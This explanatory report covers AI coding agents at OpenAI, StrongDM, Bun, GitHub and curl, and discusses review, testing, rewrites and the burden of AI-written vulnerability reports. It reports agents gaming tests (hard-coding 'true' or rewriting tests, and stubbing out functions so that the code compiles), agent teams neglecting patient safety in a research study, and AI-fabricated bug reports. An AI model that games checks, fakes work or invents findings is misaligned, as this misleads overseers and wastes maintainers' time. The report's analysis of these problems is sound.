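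The team turned some rules into automatic checks. They divided each part of the app into six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and let code in one layer use code from another only in a set direction. If an agent breaks this rule, an ordinary program rejects the change and shows an error message with instructions for fixing the code. Codex wrote these checks, but they run without AI judgment, so they give the same result every time.

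Other Codex agents clean up the code on a schedule. They compare it with the principles, grade each part of the app and submit small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that people gave these corrections a thumbs up or down, and that the agents used the ratings in their next run. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) reports that the principles came from a running list of 100 to 150 comments, and that the team had an on-call person supervise the agents while it learned to trust them.

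For ordinary changes, the agent that wrote the code reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises it until all the reviewers approve. At first, some changes were revised repeatedly without being finished. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the author agent let itself be "bullied" into doing whatever the reviewers asked. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor problems, and allowed author agents to postpone or reject requests. Changes progressed again, but the reviewers' approval became weaker evidence that a change is good.

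### How one missing timeout became a rule

In the same interview, Lopopolo describes an alarm caused by a missing timeout. A timeout limits how long a program waits for another computer to answer, and without one the program may wait forever. He would tell Codex to add the timeout and to update the team's reliability guide to require one for every network request. The table shows what happens to the flaw in the rest of the team's process.

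| What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Monitoring software |
| Find the cause and decide that every request needs a timeout | A person |
| Add the timeout and write the rule into the guide | Codex |
| Follow the rule in new code and look for violations in review | Codex |
| Block changes that break the rule | A fixed check, if the team has had Codex write one |
| Search old code for the same flaw and submit corrections | Scheduled cleanup agents |
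| Approve the corrections | A person, usually in under a minute |

AI does most of the work here, but a person decided that one failure should become a general rule. Without that decision, Codex would have repaired one request and might have left out the timeout again later. The fixed check matters too, because it blocks a change that breaks the rule even if the agent overlooked the rule in a guide.

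An interviewer objected that a rule like this can be wrong in cases nobody thought of. Lopopolo replied that the agents are allowed to push back. That works for written guidance, but a fixed check won't allow an exception until somebody changes it.

The process also can't enforce a rule that nobody has thought of yet. In another interview, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, he describes how the team's designer used Codex to add a task scheduler. Part of it ended up in the user interface code, where it didn't belong. The engineers hadn't yet written down all their requirements, and it was a person who recognised the "spaghetti" and had the change reversed. Afterwards, the team agreed that the designer would build only the visible part of a feature, to find out whether users wanted the feature.

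### More output, at an uncertain cost

The team's output kept rising. According to Lopopolo, each engineer merged about 3.5 pull requests a day in December 2025 and 5 to 10 a day in January, after GPT-5.2 arrived. Tessl reports 70 a week by June 2026, with GPT-5.5.

Tessl gives the starting figure as 3.5 pull requests per engineer a week, which would make the increase twentyfold but is too low to account for the 1,500 that three engineers merged in five months. At that rate, they would have merged only about 230. Starting from 3.5 a day, or 17.5 in a five-day week, the increase is fourfold. It is less than threefold if the daily figure includes weekends, as the team's totals suggest.

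Part of the gain seems to come from better models, since output rose over the winter holiday without any other changes. Part may come from Symphony, a system the team built to assign an agent to every open task so engineers no longer had to watch each one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports that some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with it. Such counts probably exaggerate the gain in finished work, as they did at Chen and Stratton's firms. OpenAI's counts presumably also include the cleanup agents' corrections, so a team with more to clean up would look more productive.

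Lopopolo also estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. He says the first six weeks were ten times slower than working alone. If both figures are right, the team worked about 14 times as fast as hand-coding for the remaining three and a half months. The slow start and later speedup resemble DORA's J-curve, though the models also improved greatly during those months.

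No second team built the same app by hand to check the estimate against. A team writing by hand probably wouldn't have written a million lines. Lopopolo's team divided the app into about 500 packages, far more than seven people would normally need, and had Codex rewrite parts of some public libraries instead of using them as they were. The saving is smaller if people could have made an equally useful product with less code.

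The cost is just as uncertain. Lopopolo has called it borderline negligent to use fewer than a billion tokens a day, and Latent Space puts the price of that many tokens at $2,000 to $3,000. His other interviewer takes this as the daily cost per engineer, which would be $42,000 to $63,000 a month, at least 49 times what the mid-sized company spent on Claude Code per developer. If seven engineers shared the billion tokens, the cost would be $6,000 to $9,000 each a month. OpenAI also doesn't pay the market price for its own models.

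Even at market prices, using an agent may be cheap for a difficult enough job. Codex once took about 60 hours and 350 million tokens to restructure part of the app, which Lopopolo thinks would have taken him three weeks. At Latent Space's rates, those tokens would cost about $700 to $1,050.

Some of the human work has also moved into a daily 45-minute meeting, which the team holds largely because nobody can otherwise keep track of what the agents have changed. Lopopolo, for example, didn't notice when a colleague had Codex replace the tool that connected Codex to the app. The meetings take up about 9% of a 40-hour week, nearly half as much time as the Friday cleanups did.

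### Does the app do what it should?

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded within a week in *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), published on the software author Martin Fowler's website. She admired how much tooling the team had built, but pointed out that all the measures aimed to keep the code tidy and easy to maintain, and that verification of the product's behavior was missing. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

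The first criticism is slightly too strong. Lopopolo's original account describes Codex starting the app, reproducing a reported bug, recording a video of it, and recording another after the repair. In the later interview, he adds that a person has to approve a brief test of the app before each release. Because the app goes out in separate releases, people have a chance to catch a bad change before users get it, which they wouldn't have with a website that updates with every merge. But he has published no defect rate, so outsiders can't tell how well any of this works.

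In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler argues that fixed checks reliably find duplicated code, excessive complexity and forbidden dependencies. AI reviewers can find some problems that require judgment, such as two functions that do the same thing in different ways, but they are slower and less consistent. Neither reliably detects when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or built something unnecessary. Many teams that give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests to show that the program works, which she considers "not good enough yet".

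She also doubted that the method would suit older code, where a new set of checks might produce more alerts than anyone could handle. Lopopolo largely agrees. He told Latent Space that his results came from an entirely new codebase and shouldn't be assumed to apply generally. He had, however, heard from people who were very pleased after giving his article to an agent and asking it to reorganise their code in the same way. Most companies that are struggling with AI-written code have old systems, and few have engineers with unlimited access to a leading lab's models.

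A second OpenAI team has since worked in a similar way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang, whose team used Codex to build ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. This makes it less likely that Lopopolo's team was a fluke, but it isn't independent evidence. Yang still listed "slop" and unsafe actions by agents among the problems.

### StrongDM's tests that agents can't rewrite

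The security-software company StrongDM focuses on how the software behaves, which Böckeler found missing from OpenAI's account. Its three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents soon learned to cheat. An agent asked to make a narrow test pass might write code that returns "true" for every input, or rewrite the test to match faulty code.

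The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and stores many of them outside the codebase. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, so that agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. The team then uses a language model to judge what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and the model accepts 970 of the 1,000 results. The score would be 97%, but all 30 failures could come from one scenario, such as removing a former employee's access. That scenario would then fail 60% of the time, which could be disastrous in security software. The score also depends on the judging model and on how closely the imitations match the real services.

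StrongDM is stricter than OpenAI about who may read the code, but it has a better way to handle agents that tamper with their own tests. McCarthy says that since late 2024, agents working on long tasks have begun to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors. In SlopCodeBench, however, code written by much newer models generally got worse as the models extended it. Those agents never saw the results of the hidden tests, so StrongDM's constant feedback might explain the difference, but McCarthy gives no defect rate to support this. He recommends that a team spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer.

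Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the practice upends how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

### When no agent takes responsibility for the whole

Responsibility can also get lost among the agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single Claude agents and to teams in which one agent managed eight others. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

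An agent couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily close the gap.

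Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. The table shows how much other changes improved on the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across five models. An asterisk marks results that aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |
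| Group chat | +13 points* | +4 points |
| One agent named safety lead | +26 points | +2 points* |
| Written safety requirements | +15 points | +5 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | +32 points | +9 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programming agents, with permission to change any file. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably. In the ordinary teams, agents mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents for the sepsis program, but only 16% for the recommender. They don't prove that the agents' behavior caused the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of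 team but not how the agents behaved.

The study measured how agents choose between conflicting goals, not how many bugs they write, and it tested only Claude models. Still, it suggests that adding more reviewing agents will help little if each sees only its own piece. Lopopolo's agents may avoid some of this problem, because one agent usually takes a change from the first prompt to the merge and can run the whole app while working. His team's written principles also resemble the safety requirements that helped in the experiment. But its reviewers each check for something different, such as reliability or user interface design, and tend to favour merging. A team that copies this setup could easily add one agent that must test the combined result and can block it.

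## Rewriting existing software with agents: Bun and GitHub Copilot

Lopopolo's team had to work out what its app should do while agents were building it. A team rewriting a program that people already use can take most of those decisions from the old version. Some of the best evidence that AI can remove old problems from software comes from such rewrites.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude agents translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the project look successful. But he describes several of its mistakes in detail and shows the code that caused them.

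### Why Bun's team wanted to leave Zig

A running program borrows memory from the computer and has to return each piece exactly once. If it never returns a piece, memory slowly fills up, and if it uses a piece after returning it, or returns it twice, it can crash. JavaScript handles this automatically, while Zig programmers write most of the clean-up by hand. Bun has to combine the two, and its 535,000 lines of Zig kept producing leaks and crashes.

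The team already tested every commit with a tool that detects memory errors and fed Bun random inputs around the clock, but the same types of bug kept coming back. Sumner considered stricter coding rules, but people would have had to follow them every time. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Rust also frees memory automatically once the code no longer needs it.

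Before coding agents, this would rarely have justified a rewrite. The programmer Joel Spolsky warned in 2000 that rewriting from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, explains that odd-looking lines in old code often fix bugs nobody remembers, so a company that throws the code away runs into those bugs again. Rewrites also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month plan can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old program, which the new one then needs too.

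Eleven days leaves little time for that. Sumner also avoided much of the problem Babushka describes, because the agents translated the old code file by file, including its odd lines, instead of designing a new program.

### How 64 agents shared the work

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through the data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to stay available. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

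Up to 64 agents worked at once. At first they undid each other's work because several were saving and resetting files in the same folder, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. In both cases he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

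None of the first full draft worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then got Bun's basic commands running and moved on to its tests. Those tests are written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so the team could run the same ones on the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. He reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests.

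The reviewing agents caught some serious errors that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code had an outside library close a connection after a short delay, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Rust is supposed to prevent this type of bug, but its compiler can't check what a library written in another language does.

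### What the tests caught and what they missed

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. All of them had passed the tests, the compiler and at least two AI reviewers.

One fault involved text files in UTF-16, a format that uses two bytes for most letters. A file containing the word "Hi" has six bytes, two for a marker at the start and four for the letters. Both versions of Bun could read it. But if a damaged file had a stray seventh byte, the Zig version ignored it and returned "Hi", while the Rust version crashed. A test with a seven-byte file would have caught this before the merge, but evidently nobody had written one. With that test, an agent could have fixed the error without asking anybody, because the Zig version shows what should happen.

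In another case, the Zig and Rust code looked almost the same but behaved differently. Both languages have a command for checking an assumption while a program runs, and Bun's Zig code had a necessary step inside one of these checks. The agents chose a Rust command that works in the version developers use for debugging but is left out of the version users get, so the necessary step was left out too. This broke automatic page updates for some web developers.

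Tests based on the old program can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. The agents copied an error in how Bun stored its list of long file names, which only mattered once the list was full. The original Zig version had room for 8.4 million names, so projects were unlikely to fill it. But an agent had left a temporary value in the Rust code that reduced the limit to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded it.

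A new feature has no old program to copy. Suppose the online shop from the first section rewrites its checkout in Rust, and the new code sends a parcel to the customer's first address instead of the second. An existing test fails, and an agent can keep changing the code until the test passes. Now suppose the shop asks an agent to let customers delete an address, but doesn't say what should happen to a parcel that is about to go there. The agent might write code that cancels the order and a test that checks for the cancellation. The test would pass, even if the shop would rather have phoned the customer.

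*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that agents miss the behaviour hidden in the old system. On ordinary work, much of what agents write is never used. Microsoft reports that over ten months, the team behind .NET, its software for building and running programs, merged 535 of a coding agent's 878 pull requests (61%).

Even in a rewrite, somebody occasionally has to decide whether the old behaviour was right. One Bun test expected an error when a settings file contained 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version failed the test because it needed less memory and could therefore read the file.

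### GitHub's rewrite, one piece at a time

GitHub rewrote the software that runs Copilot's agent, including its tools and its calls to AI models, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents. The figures in the table come from Sumner, Engineer's Codex and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

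| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without AI | three people for a year | a whole team for a year or two |
| How the code was merged | all at once | 128 pull requests |

GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the new code and connected it to other software. In his accounting, Toub adds about three weeks of his time to the AI bill, but his colleagues' hours would have to be added too.

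The estimates of the work without AI come from the engineers who led the two projects, and nobody can check them. They also may not be the best comparison, because Sumner says that without AI his team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, reports Toub's similar argument that agents made a whole category of projects feasible. So the AI bill was extra spending for both companies, and it has to be justified by better software or cheaper maintenance.

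GitHub replaced one component at a time while the rest of the team kept adding features, and it shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. It ran its existing whole-program tests against the new components throughout. For one large component, Toub used 15 agent sessions, each on its own branch.

Julien Danjou also moved a tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, which took weeks rather than years because the tool was small. He argues that this approach only looks slow. If a team replaces everything at once, the tests can pass while nobody knows what they have merged, which he calls "merging hope". Sumner preferred to replace everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages, and teams don't always remove it. Both methods worked, but a fault in one component is easier to trace when only that component has changed.

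A team can also compare the new program with the old one much more strictly. Willison (2026) quotes a developer at the web browser project Ladybird who used AI tools to translate about 25,000 lines of Ladybird's JavaScript engine in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This works well for a component that turns one piece of text into another, but less well for an agent like Copilot, whose AI model may answer the same question differently each time.

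### Who understands the new code

Nobody read all of GitHub's new code, as Jovanović points out. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, to read 800,000 lines. The average pull request would have had about 6,250 lines, over nine times the average for Lopopolo's team.

Sumner didn't try to read every line either. He checked that the reviewing agents were noticing differences between the two versions, and he compared many of the files himself. He argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust code because it is almost a line-by-line translation, and the samples he prints support this.

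This advantage will probably fade as the code gradually becomes less like the version people knew. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some memory checks to the programmer. The team plans to shrink these sections and make the rest look more like ordinary Rust.

Critics also doubt that these results would carry over to older systems. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. It calls the idea that AI lets a few engineers modernise a huge system within months dangerously naive. Sumner's agents worked at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the speed is possible, but Bun had an excellent set of tests and its original author supervised the work. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, writes that in old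 systems the code no longer fully describes how everything behaves, because other teams have come to depend on things nobody wrote down. An agent could translate every line of such a system correctly and still break something when the team switches over.

### Did maintenance become cheaper?

The rewrite improved Bun. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, while the rewrite introduced 19. In one test, which prepared the same project for release 2,000 times without restarting Bun, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. Most speed tests showed gains of 2% to 5%.

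The count of 19 faults may have been too low, because the Rust version was still a preview in July and most Bun users hadn't tried it. But it was already in demanding use in Claude Code, which has run on it since 17 June. Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

It is harder to tell whether later changes took less work. The best sign that they did is that the team fixed memory leaks in Rust that it had already tried to fix in Zig. It didn't merge the Zig fix because it was hard to be confident in the result. But after merging the rewrite, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and started testing more parts of Bun with random inputs, which would have turned up bugs in any language. To separate the effect of the rewrite from that of the extra review and testing, Sumner could compare how long similar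 repairs took before and after the rewrite, and how often they had to be redone. Toub could do the same at GitHub, where the reported gains are in speed and memory use.

Neither project clearly shows AI fixing problems that AI created. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, before language models could help. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, partly blames Sumner's way of working for Bun's problems. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley recalls him as a newcomer who rushed into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve and produced mediocre engineering, though he learned a great deal. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, and acknowledges that its other users don't have Bun's bugs. GitHub did its rewrite mainly because the old software made it difficult for other programs to run Copilot's agent inside themselves, not because the code was messy.

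Debt that AI creates may be harder to remove with a rewrite. Rust dealt with many of Bun's memory errors because its compiler checks for them, but compilers don't check for duplicated or tangled code. If the shop's code has four copies of the address form, a faithful translation will too. Agents could merge them into one and use the old tests to check that the form still works, though tests that an agent wrote are a weaker check.

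*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that can help with part of this. The tool runs the old and new programs on the same inputs, then adds deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. This can show a team how much the tests would miss, but someone who knows what the software is for still has to make sure the tests check for the right behavior.

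## curl: AI-written reports that cost time and AI tools that find real bugs

In November 2026, someone outside the curl project published a Rust version of curl that AI agents had written for about $8,600. curl transfers data over the internet and has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, writes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that the copy was already out of date. The agents worked on it for a little over three weeks, and in that time his team fixed about 200 bugs in the original.

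Stenberg's bigger problem was the number of reports that maintainers had to check. According to his weekly email of 18 September 2026, the project had by then confirmed 81 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) that year, although in May it had expected about 55 for the whole year. People outside the project now use AI to search curl's code for flaws, and a few maintainers have to check whatever they send. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it. Unlike overloaded reviewers in a company, curl's maintainers don't share an employer with the people whose submissions they check.

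### Reports of flaws that didn't exist

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a program that paid for reports of real vulnerabilities. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In the early years, more than 15% of reports were correct. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that this share fell below 5% in 2025.

Some of the new reports were entirely made up. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg shows that one report named a function that doesn't exist, described a crash that doesn't happen, and included fake debugging output. Such reports still sound confident and technical, so someone who knows the code has to check them.

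In July 2025, about a fifth of all reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". He estimates in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If the average was four hours per report, finding each real vulnerability took the team 80 hours of checking when 5% of reports were right, and about 27 hours when 15% were.

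Sending a report took almost no time or money, and the average reward was about $1,150. Someone who thought an AI-written report had a 1% chance of earning that much could expect an average of $11.50 per report, which is good pay for five minutes' work.

Penalties didn't stop these reports. Willison quotes a May 2025 post in which Stenberg began asking all reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent slop, but banned users could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and reports then fell sharply. It had also moved reporting from the bug bounty site HackerOne to GitHub, which may have contributed to the drop. The bounty also doesn't fully explain why curl had received so many of these reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too and saw no comparable rise.

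### Lists of bugs that the maintainers wanted

In August 2025, while false reports were still arriving, Google's Big Sleep team sent curl the first accurate report that seemed to come from AI. A month later, the security researcher Joshua Rogers began reporting flaws he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Rogers told the Swedish news site etn.se that he had hesitated because he feared ending up in curl's "hall of shame". When Stenberg heard how Rogers was finding the bugs, he asked for the whole unchecked list.

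Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) reports that Rogers's first list contained more than 200 possible problems and led to about 50 fixes. Rogers sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI analyser, sent others. According to Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025, the maintainers had by then worked through 809 items and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

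One bug had gone unnoticed for over a decade. At one point during a login, curl expects a message of exactly four bytes. If the message had a different length, the code reported an error and stopped without releasing the memory it had reserved. A malicious server could repeat this until the memory ran out. Ordinary tests find such a leak only if they send a message of the wrong length. Older analysers need a complete, working build of the program, and curl has too many possible combinations of parts to build them all. The AI tools could read all the code without building it.

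Stenberg was delighted with the lists, even though the 15% is no better than the bounty's success rate in its good years. Few of the items were complete false alarms, and he often learned something even from the ones he rejected. Reviewing them was also quick. He and one colleague did most of the work on the first list in a couple of days, which is about 12 minutes per item if they spent a combined 40 hours on it.

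Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that AI analysers led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. These fixes are useful but have not transformed curl's bug fixing, since the project normally fixes several hundred bugs in every release.

Stenberg also changed his mind about AI review. In October 2025 he found GitHub Copilot's reviews "mostly underwhelming" and didn't use them. By the following May, the project was using Copilot and another tool, Augment, alongside human reviewers, and he thought its merged code would be worse without the two tools. He doesn't say how many bugs they catch, but his praise is more convincing because he had earlier rejected AI review.

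### Accurate reports, and many more of them

In March 2026, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, without rewards. The false reports had nearly disappeared. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities again, but reports overall were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools contributed more to the trend than the end of curl's bounty did.

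Newer tools therefore largely solved the problem of invented flaws, but they left the maintainers with more work. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026. For each report, the team has to work out whether the claim is true and how much it matters. If the flaw is real, someone has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and publish a detailed warning. The October release came with 24 such warnings, and the team prepared 55 patches for older versions, according to Stenberg's email of 16 October 2026.

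Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week before this. In *The pressure* (2026), he writes that his wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and a few other projects, including ImageMagick, followed. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had time again for features and delayed pull requests. It kept helping paying customers, but the pause brought in no new ones, so the companies that depend on curl evidently weren't worried enough to pay.

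At the earlier rate, more than 30 reports would have arrived in July. Only seven arrived in the first week of August, according to Stenberg's email of 7 August 2026, so most people hadn't been waiting to send theirs. But the relief didn't last, and by mid-September 20 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication.

They included curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which a researcher at Anthropic found with the company's OSS-Scanner. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. If Anthropic had found this in July, its report might have had to wait. When people tell Stenberg to *ignore the slop* (2026), he makes the good point that refusing to read accurate reports because AI helped write them would leave users exposed. The flaw was a memory error that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented.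 Stenberg counts only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities as errors of that kind, but this was the worst of them.

The team scanned the code first but still received these reports. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. Aisle then sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Companies keep searching curl without a bounty because finding a flaw in such well-tested software is good advertising, as that headline shows.

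### What a report costs its readers

Suppose a small team receives ten security reports a week. Each report takes ten minutes to write with an AI tool and four hours for the team to check. If a report describes a real flaw, the team spends another six hours patching it, warning the public and fixing older versions.

| Reports in a week | Hours checking | Hours fixing | Total | Hours per real flaw |
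|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 1 is real | 40 | 6 | 46 | 46 |
| The same, but a filter removes 5 false ones | 20 | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| 20, of which 2 are real, and a filter removes 10 false ones | 40 | 12 | 52 | 26 |
| 10, all real | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| 10, all real, with a demonstration and a tested patch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 |

An AI filter that removes five false reports without taking any of the team's time saves 20 hours. But if senders then submit twice as many reports, the team has 26 more hours of work and is worse off than before it had the filter.

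If every report is accurate, the workload is still more than double that of the first week. Users get ten repairs instead of one, and the team spends far fewer hours per repair, but it still has to find 54 extra hours. The last row assumes that a demonstration and a tested patch cut checking to one hour and fixing to two. More AI could help here, because the sender would do some of the work the team does now.

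curl's reports are only partly like that. Most now include a good demonstration of the problem, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's job. A few patches are almost exactly right, but more often a person has to read an overlong report and write the fix.

In his slides, Stenberg quotes a more extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security products. An AI scan of a business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, sorting them would take 1,780 hours, which the company prices at $128,000. The company has a reason to make other people's scans look expensive, but the arithmetic holds if each finding needs half an hour.

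### When every bug is labelled a vulnerability

Even accurate reports can be unwelcome. After the high-severity discovery, curl joined Anthropic's scanning programme and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how he added them to the project's public list over several days to soften the effect on his team. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one report suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

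Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems. But Stenberg considered most of them trivial and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued. Leaving would save time but risk missing another serious flaw. Other people with similar tools would probably report many of the same bugs anyway.

Aisle had sent a much longer list of 160 bugs in September, but it caused less trouble. According to Stenberg's email of 25 September 2026, Aisle had labelled them as ordinary bugs and included patches for many, so the maintainers could choose which to fix and in what order. Maintainers have to put a claimed vulnerability ahead of other work until someone has checked it. Stenberg finds that AI is still poor at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which limits how much an AI filter could help. A filter that made the same judgments as Anthropic's scanner would have passed all 45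 findings as vulnerabilities.

Aisle's staff also stayed to help. Rogers, who now works there, had become the fourth most frequent contributor of changes to curl in 2026. Rogers and Aisle, like the bounty hunters, used language models and sent many claims that led to no fix. The clearest difference between the useful AI work and the harmful kind is that Rogers and Aisle took on some of the repairs, while the bounty hunters left the maintainers to find out whether there was anything to repair.

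### Limits that apply to everyone

curl's newer rules limit how much the team has to handle, whoever or whatever produced it. Asking people whether they used AI no longer separates good reports from bad ones, since Stenberg says that every recent report involved it. In October 2026, when about ten reports a day were arriving, the team decided to handle all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He hoped that more people would share the work.

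By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. In his email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg writes that many of them had help from AI, and that some picked up publicly listed bugs and sent fixes. He also spends more time reviewing their work.

Some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspects they don't understand their own changes. curl therefore lowered its limit on open pull requests to two per person, according to his email of 24 October 2026. The Pi project avoids more reviewing by automatically closing strangers' pull requests, but curl's limit still lets strangers prove useful, and five of the year's newcomers have had ten or more changes accepted. Debian requires a person to review every pull request, which protects quality but doesn't limit how many are waiting. curl also has a person approve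 every change, with help from AI reviewers.

These rules haven't ended the pressure on the curl team. In his email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg reports that Anthropic had sent another 25 findings, all low-severity. The team was preparing a release with 19 vulnerabilities to announce, so it put the new findings aside until after the release.
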